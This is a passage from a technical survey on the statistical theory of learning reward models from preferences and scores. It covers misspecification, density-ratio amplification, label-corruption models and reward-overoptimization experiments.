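C multiplies only the term that vanishes. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the floor on the root-mean-square error is about 0.21, compared with 0.5 for least squares. In a one-step problem with numerical rewards, a policy that maximizes f̂ has regret of at most 8ε in the limit, because f̂ is off by less than 4ε except on a vanishing share of the data.

The constants are large. The guarantee beats the worst case of least squares only if C is above 17. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 100, the statistical term takes about 2.2 million labels to fall below the floor. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the 17 to 10 by setting τ = 2ε, but the statistical term then shrinks only like 1/√n. They don't know the best possible constant.

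### Conditions and failed alternatives

The theorem needs pointwise misspecification and bounded density ratios. It is stated for a finite class, but Amortila and colleagues expect it to hold for infinite classes too.

The learner doesn't need to know ε. It can try thresholds that are powers of two, keeping all candidates with a low enough score for each. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some candidate is kept at that threshold and every larger one, and outputs that candidate. The learner still can't use this to choose a radius for pessimism, because it gets an accurate function but doesn't learn how accurate it is.

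Computation is the main obstacle. A small change in f can move data points into or out of the comparison, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex. Amortila and colleagues say the objective does not appear tractable and leave a practical version to future work.

Two simpler ideas fail:

- *Averaging candidates.* If the two predictors have equal training error, methods that allow weighted averages choose the one halfway between them. Its error on the rare inputs is (√C + 1)·ε/2, or 0.275 here, which still grows with √C.
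- *Minimizing the largest residual.* Suppose a label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The correct prediction of 1/4 misses by up to 3/4, while a prediction of 1/2 never misses by more than 1/2, so this method picks 1/2 whatever the amount of data. It is therefore unsuitable for win-or-lose labels.

The contest between pairs of candidates isn't enough without the filter. Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, study an estimator that also minimizes over f and maximizes over a rival h, but with the objective

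(1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · sign(h(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)).

This is large if the labels tend to fall on the same side of f as h does. The goal is a small mean absolute error on the data distribution itself, and standard losses can do badly even there. For example, if one predictor is off by 1 on 1% of inputs and exact elsewhere, and another is off by 0.09 everywhere, the second has lower squared loss but nine times the mean absolute error. Minimizing squared loss or log loss can give an error of order √ε when the best possible error is ε. Li and colleagues prove that sign betting keeps the error within 3ε plus a vanishing term, and that no method restricted to members of the class can guarantee a smaller factor.

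However, sign betting chooses the wrong predictor in the amplification example. The concentrated predictor has a mean absolute error of 0.0049 on the data, against 0.05 for the spread one, and it scores better on the objective by about the same margin. A small average error also gives weak protection under optimization. For best-of-N sampling, Li and colleagues bound the reward lost, relative to the best of the N candidates, by N times the mean absolute error. If that error is 0.01, the bound reaches the full reward range at N = 100.

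### Density ratios and features

Amortila and colleagues also apply their filter to offline reinforcement learning over many steps. A standard method there looks for a value function that agrees with its own Bellman targets. It compares each candidate's fit to those targets with the best fit any rival achieves. The modified method makes this comparison only where the candidate and the rival differ by at least τ. Its regret is of order

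[ε + √(C·log(|R|/δ)/n)] / (1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which each step discounts later rewards. The standard method has √C·ε in place of ε. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and C = 100, the floor is 0.1 instead of 1, ignoring constants, on a scale where the total reward can reach 10.

The theorem assumes that some value function in the class is within ε of its own target everywhere, and that every member's target is within ε of some function in the class. It also assumes all-policy coverage, meaning that C bounds the density ratio of every policy the learner might output.

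The lower bounds for misspecified linear problems don't necessarily rule out such a result, because they use a *feature-based* coefficient, similar to the relative condition number. This coefficient depends only on whether the data vary in the directions the policy uses, so it can be small even if none of the policy's responses appear in the data. It is never larger than the largest density ratio.

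In the earlier example of a response hidden among a million, the feature-based coefficient is about 1,000 and the density ratio is a million. With a feasible amount of data, the unavoidable error grows with the square root of the feature-based coefficient, up to logarithms. If density ratios are bounded, the error floor can be of order ε, once there is enough data for the larger coefficient. Before this result, a learner could avoid amplification under bounded density ratios by estimating each state separately, but the amount of data required grew with the number of states.

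### A version for comparisons

Amortila and colleagues list other loss functions as future work, and there doesn't seem to be a published version for preference data. We can sketch one for a finite reward class, with both responses in each comparison drawn from π_ref.

We write z for the difference between the rewards that a function r assigns to the two responses in a pair. This difference is z̄ under r̄, the accurate member of the class, and z⋆ under the true reward. The predicted probability that the first response wins is σ(z), and y is 1 if it wins. We keep squared loss on the predicted probabilities but filter by reward differences, counting a pair only if the values of z under two candidate reward functions differ by at least τ. Errors that depend only on the prompt cancel from z, so they affect neither the loss nor the filter.

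The first step of the proof needs the most care because σ is flat in places, so a large error in reward may be a small error in probability. If r̄ has pointwise error ε, then z̄ is within 2ε of z⋆. With τ = 6ε, any r that disagrees with r̄ on a counted pair has a z at least 4ε from z⋆. The slope of σ changes by a factor of at most e^t over a distance t, so the probability error of r is at least (1 − e^(−4ε)) times the slope at z⋆, and the probability error of r̄ is at most (e^(2ε) − 1) times that slope. So r has the larger error whenever ε is below about 0.24, whatever the reward range. The other two steps hold with slightly different constants.

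In the comparison version of the two-predictor example, τ is 0.3. The predictors differ by only 0.1 on pairs of common responses from different halves, so the filtered objective excludes those pairs. They differ by 0.4 or 0.5 on pairs with one rare response, which make up 2% of the data. On these pairs, the concentrated predictor gives the common response a 50% chance of winning, but the true rate is 62%. With 10,000 comparisons, the filtered objective picks the spread predictor about 97% of the time, while maximum likelihood eventually settles on the concentrated one.

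The filter also combines with pessimism. The learner keeps every reward function whose filtered score is low enough, which includes r̄ with high probability, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. All remaining functions agree with r̄ to within 6ε, except on pairs that become negligible as n grows. The earlier proof for pessimism then gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 8ε + c · κ · √(C·log(|R|/δ)/n),

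where C belongs to the comparator alone. The table compares this floor with the one for the enlarged confidence set, for rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01.

| C of the comparator | Enlarged confidence set | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The filtered set again requires an upper limit on ε, and searching it is at least as hard as running the original algorithm.

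Independent contamination fits the same scheme because it causes a pointwise error, shifting the preference probability of every pair by at most α. If R contains the true reward and the learner filters by predicted probability with τ = 3α, the surviving reward functions predict preferences within 3α of the truth on all but a vanishing share of the data, and the pessimistic policy has a floor of 3κα. With α = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this floor is 0.15 for any finite C. An ordinary least-squares fit multiplies the corresponding error by √C.

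The factor κ remains, and the example with lopsided comparisons shows that no algorithm can avoid it in general. The argument also fails against an adaptive attacker, who can shift the preference probabilities of a rare response by far more than α.

### Regressing reward differences

Annotators or automatic graders sometimes give numerical scores instead of preferences. The learner can then fit either the scores themselves or the differences between scores for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches.

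Suppose a long answer is worth 0.2 more than a short one on every prompt, and answers to easy prompts score 1 point higher than answers of the same length to hard prompts. Half the prompts are hard, and the reference policy writes long answers for 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones. Regressing score on length gives long answers a disadvantage of 0.4, because most of them are answers to hard prompts. Regressing on differences between answers to the same prompt gives the correct advantage of 0.2.

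When the class misses the true reward only by such a prompt-only term, and there are m prompts with k responses each, Lee and colleagues' bounds on the mean squared error, after centring under π_ref, are of order

- 2ε² + [(F² + F·B)/m + v/(mk)] · log(|R|/δ) for the scores,
- [F²/m + (v + F·B)/(mk)] · log(|R|/δ) for the differences.

F is the largest value of any function in the class, B the largest possible score and v the variance of the noise. Unlike elsewhere, ε here includes errors that depend only on the prompt. With ε = 0.05 and C = 10, the term 2ε² alone allows a regret of 0.42, even though the class represents every difference between responses exactly. Taking differences removes this term and lets extra responses per prompt reduce the term F·B. Errors that vary between responses remain, and these cause the amplification with preference data.

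For linear classes, using differences can increase the variance. Suppose there is one prompt and each response has a single feature, which equals 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest. Every score gives information about the one unknown coefficient, but a difference does so only if the two features differ, which happens in 2% of pairs. A factor in the lower-order part of the bound is then about 13 times as large for differences as for scores. Lee and colleagues also give an example where scores have the worse geometry, so neither method is always better.

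In the synthetic experiment with no prompt-only term, regression on scores had lower regret than regression on differences in all eight instances, at every positive rate of informative comparisons tested. When informative comparisons were rare, regression on differences came to have lower regret as the prompt-only term grew.

They also trained linear scorers on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 800 prompts and up to 512 responses per prompt. Each of three existing reward models was used in turn as the true reward. With 64 or more responses per prompt, differences gave lower average regret for all three, and at 512 the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. It remains open whether the same trade-off appears with Bradley–Terry labels and logistic loss.

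### Changing the data

The methods so far use a fixed dataset. Collecting new comparisons during training can reduce C itself, but the problem is then no longer offline. In the two-predictor example, the policy trained on the concentrated predictor always gives the rare response. If annotators compare 100 of its outputs with common responses, the common ones win about 62 times, rather than the predicted 50. A dataset from π_ref would need about 5,000 comparisons to contain 100 such pairs.

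Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that under a KL penalty a better policy also provides better coverage. Let π_β be the policy with the highest penalized reward, G the amount by which the current policy falls short of it, and C the coverage coefficient of π_β relative to the current policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then

C ≤ 1 + K·G/β, where K = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x) and x = e^(2R/β).

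As training closes the gap G, C approaches 1. This requires the penalty, because without it a policy could be almost optimal and still never give the best response. The bound is informative only when the penalty is strong. For R = 1 and G = 0.1, it gives C ≤ 1.9 at β = 1 and C ≤ 13 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, K is about 485 million, so G would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the bound to guarantee C ≤ 2.

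Huang and colleagues use this result to speed up learning with existing reward models of unknown quality, such as models trained on a related task. Their algorithm alternates between running an ordinary online method and taking responses from the most promising of several candidate policies. The candidates are the optimal policy for each existing reward model, plus one policy learned from all comparisons so far with Liu and colleagues' regularized preference optimization. Annotators compare each response with one from π_ref.

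With W existing models, the best of which leads to a policy with gap D, the regret summed over T rounds grows like W·√T while T is below about W²/D². For large enough T, it grows like √T, regardless of the complexity of the policy class. With four models and D = 0.1, the W·√T growth ends after about 1,600 rounds, ignoring constants that are exponential in the reward range. Transfer therefore reduces the statistical term, mainly early in training. The existing models' errors cause no lasting error, because the human labels eventually lead the algorithm to favour the policy learned from the comparisons.

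Neither new comparisons nor transfer reduces ε. Huang and colleagues assume that the learner's own policy class contains π_β. If it doesn't, better coverage can bring √C·ε down towards ε but no further, and new data may also change which wrong member of the class fits best. The choice of new data then matters. In regression experiments in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), the true curve was cubic and the model was too simple to fit it. Selecting points mainly for how informative they seemed led to larger errors than selecting them at random.

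## How informative are the bounds for language models?

At realistic settings, many of these bounds exceed the maximum possible regret. For example, the corruption term in the guarantee for Square χPO is e^(2R)·(V/R)·√C·√α, up to hidden constants. With R = V = 1, C = 10, α = 0.05 and those constants set to 1, the term is about 5.2, but regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the other values unchanged, the term falls below 1 only if α is under about 0.2%.

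The statistical term is no more informative for a large network. A model with 0.6 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(9.6 billion) policies, so log|Π| can reach 6.7 billion. At that value, it takes 3.6 trillion comparisons to bring the term below 1. If training changes only a linear layer on top of d fixed features, log|Π| is about d. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, and with that many the number of comparisons required falls to 2.2 million.

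### Which factors come from the proof?

The exponent 2R is larger than it needs to be. It comes from the slope of σ at ±2R, where the algorithm clips reward differences. But true differences never exceed R in magnitude, and the average slope of σ between a true difference and a clipped one is steeper than the slope at ±2R. By our calculation, using the average slope replaces e^(2R) with about R·e^R for large R. At R = 5, the factor falls from 22,026 to about 750.

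The earlier example with lopsided comparisons shows that some exponential dependence on R is unavoidable, but it matters less when most comparisons are close. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew Bradley–Terry labels from the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and 33.6% of the labels favored the lower-scoring response. If every pair had the same reward gap, that gap would be 0.68, and the factor for converting probabilities to rewards would be only 4.5.

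The square root on α is probably an artefact too, since Zhou and colleagues expect a linear term under independent contamination. Whether the √C factor is also an artefact depends on how the labels are corrupted. The filtered method sketched in the previous section has no C in its floor under independent contamination, but an adaptive attacker can exploit poor coverage. If the rare response in the earlier example made up 10% of π_ref's output, so that C = 10, an attacker could still hide whether it is better or worse by reversing 4.2% of all labels, which would force a regret of at least 0.5.

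| At R = V = 1, C = 10, α = 0.05 | Value |
|---|---|
| Corruption term of Square χPO | 5.2 |
| The same term with α in place of √α | 1.2 |
| Floor of the filtered method, independent contamination | 0.76 |
| Regret forced by independent contamination | at least 0.05 |
| Regret forced by an adaptive attacker | at least 0.5 |

### Can α be measured?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) estimated label noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions.

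| Dataset | Annotators | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | humans and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | humans | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | humans | 39.0% |
| SHP | humans | 47.8% |

Even the lowest of these figures is about eight times the 0.2% at which the corruption term becomes informative, but none of them is an estimate of α. The Bradley–Terry labels of Aouad and colleagues contained no corruption, yet a third of them contradicted the underlying scores. A tool like Cleanlab would therefore report high noise in a dataset of close comparisons even if every annotator were honest and careful. The 48% for SHP may mainly reflect the model's poor ability to predict the labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates of more than 25% for HH-RLHF, so the numbers also depend on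 the method.

Several labels per comparison would help somewhat, because with enough of them we can estimate the observed preference probability p̃. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with such labels, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. But p̃ alone doesn't determine α. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes disagreement to ambiguous text, subjective interpretation or different values. None of these is an error, although different values can still mean that no common reward function fits the labels.

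*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator gives each wrong answer, but it has to assume that every comparison has a true preference. On a question of taste, an annotator with unusual but stable preferences would count as unreliable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) instead splits the variation in labels into components for the item, the annotator and the context.

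Annotators also contradict themselves, which differences in values between people can't explain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, the median annotator did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the prompts weren't identical.

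If fatigue or mood causes the errors, they are probably not independent either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether an annotator's changing state distorts labels systematically. A tired annotator might favour short answers for an hour. The random-flip model excludes such errors because they depend on content, and the independent contamination model excludes them because they cluster within a session. Only the adaptive model covers them, and it has the highest floors.

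Planting comparisons with an obvious winner gives a partial check on the corruption rate. If the winner loses 2% of the time, at most 2% of those labels are corrupted against it. But annotators may be more careless on difficult pairs, and a deliberate attacker would answer the obvious ones correctly.

### Why doesn't held-out accuracy reveal ε?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy reflects average error, with each kind of response weighted by how often π_ref produces it. Suppose a reward model badly overrates responses that make up 0.01% of the output of π_ref. These responses appear in about 0.02% of comparisons, so they can lower accuracy by at most about 0.02 percentage points. That drop is too small to detect with 10,000 comparisons, where the standard error for a reward model with 70% accuracy is 0.46 points.

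Checking the test responses one by one could still miss rare overrated responses, even if the checker could recognize every one in the test set. If none of the 20,000 responses in the test set is badly overrated, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such responses have a total probability below 0.015%. If their total probability were 0.015%, best-of-N sampling with N = 8,192 would draw at least one for 71% of prompts, and it would return one if they had the highest fitted reward.

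The pointwise ε is even harder to measure because it depends on the best member of the class, which training may not find. Bounding it from above would require an argument about what the network can represent.

### Why are density ratios over long responses so extreme?

A language model generates a response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the density ratio of the response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a policy makes every token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

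By Jensen's inequality, C is at least exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the policy from π_ref. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, so C is at least 22,000. We can estimate the KL divergence by averaging log ratios over samples from the policy, but averaging the ratios gives a poor estimate of C. If the log ratio is roughly normal, as a sum over many tokens may be, then C = exp(2·KL), or 485 million here. In that case, the average depends mostly on responses that the policy gives about once in 250,000 samples.

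The comparator's C is easier to handle because the analyst chooses the comparator. A policy that returns the best of 20 draws from π_ref under the true reward has C = 10.3, regardless of response length. With C = 10, the bound therefore compares the trained model with roughly this best-of-20 policy. Any comparator with C = 10 has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2.3 over the whole response.

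Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating coverage before deploying an offline policy and withholding it if coverage is poor. One suggested measure is the leverage score, which shows how unusual a response's features are relative to the data. A score based on the model's last hidden layer avoids the product over tokens. But it measures coverage correctly only if the reward is linear in those features, and Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary deep-network features can create false confidence.

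### Do the predicted shapes appear?

Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, label noise and optimization strength separately. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model and formed 300 pairs. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized against these reward models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using either best-of-N sampling or reweighting the responses as a KL penalty would. They recorded the highest true reward reached during optimization.

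With noiseless labels, the smallest reward model and best-of-N, the peak gain over π_ref closely followed a + b·√(log n), with an R² of 0.992. Curves in log n, √n and n had R² values of 0.990, 0.803 and 0.571. The √(log n) and log n fits are statistically indistinguishable here, although the larger reward models favour √(log n). √(log n) grows very slowly, rising by 1.02 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and by another 0.10 if the data is then doubled.

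A 1/√n statistical error is compatible with a guaranteed gain over π_ref that grows like √(log n). The bound for Square χPO holds for any comparator if β is chosen for it, including a policy that returns the best of m draws from π_ref by true reward. If rewards are normally distributed, this policy's advantage over π_ref grows like √(2·log m) standard deviations, while its C is about m/2. With more data, the guarantee becomes useful for larger m, roughly in proportion to n, which gives the √(log n) growth.

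An error floor would end that growth, because √C·ε increases with m however large n is. The fits show no clear ceiling up to 300,000 comparisons, but they could have missed a gentle flattening because none of the four fitted curves has a ceiling. The experiment also increased the data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the gain may come from seeing more kinds of prompts, which could hide a floor that would appear on a fixed set of prompts.

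Replacing the noiseless labels with Bradley–Terry draws left the shape much the same, with an R² of 0.951 for the smallest reward model under best-of-N. The theory predicts no floor in this case, because label noise without corruption affects only the statistical term. The experiment therefore doesn't test the floors for corrupted labels.

Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses to agree or disagree with statements, flipped the preference labels at several rates, and measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs wrongly. They prove that for two well-separated groups of statements, this error stays near zero up to a flip rate of about 1/2 − √(log n/n), ignoring constants, which is 0.34 for n = 200 and 0.44 for n = 2,000. They report that the measured decline in ranking accuracy depended on the data distribution, as their theory predicts. The experiment can't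 show amplification, because the test pairs come from the training distribution, or errors in the size of rewards, because it measures only how pairs are ordered.

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that lets an attacker choose the labels, holds α fixed and measures regret as n grows.

For distance from π_ref, the basic pattern has been known since 2023, when Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises roughly like the square root of the KL divergence and then levels off or falls. The worst-case bound allows the learned policy's error to grow like √C. A milder law holds if the fitted reward's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For any t > 0, an entropy inequality that Aouad and colleagues apply to rewards gives

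t·E_π[e] ≤ KL + log E_ref[exp(t·e)] ≤ KL + t²s²/2,

and the best choice of t gives E_π[e] ≤ s·√(2·KL). The table shows both limits for best-of-N, in multiples of the root-mean-square error.

| N | KL divergence | Worst case, √C | Normal tails, √(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 23 | 3.4 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 64 | 4.0 |

This could explain why best-of-N often does much better than its bound. Nobody knows whether the errors of real reward models have such light tails. Aouad and colleagues checked only the distribution of true scores, on four prompts, and found it moderately skewed towards low values. Their theory doesn't predict a decline either, because it assumes that the fitted reward equals the average true reward given the data, and optimizing such a reward harder never lowers the expected true reward.

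### What can a vacuous bound be used for?

Both terms in the bound for Square χPO share the factor e^(2R)·(V/R)·√C, so they are equal when n = log|Π|/α. With 4,096 features and α = 0.05, that is about 82,000 comparisons, beyond which halving α lowers the bound more than doubling n. If the true dependence on α is linear, the terms are equal at 1.6 million comparisons instead. Steier proposes a similar use of such bounds, splitting the data requirement into factors for coverage, complexity and the learner's objective to find the bottleneck.

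Upper bounds alone are a weak basis for ranking algorithms, because a larger bound may only reflect a looser proof. A ranking is safer when one method's upper bound is below another's lower bound on the same problem. This holds for χPO over DPO with single-policy coverage, and for disagreement-based regression over least squares with a misspecified class. Even then, the ranking concerns the worst case and depends on how quality is measured, as the dispute over best-of-N shows.

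Comparing the bounds under different assumptions is often more useful than looking at their values. At α = 0.05 and C = 10, replacing independent contamination with an adaptive attacker raises the unavoidable regret in our examples from 0.05 to 0.5. Under an adaptive attacker, cutting α from 5% to 4% hardly changes that regret, so it matters more to find out whether someone can choose which labels to corrupt.
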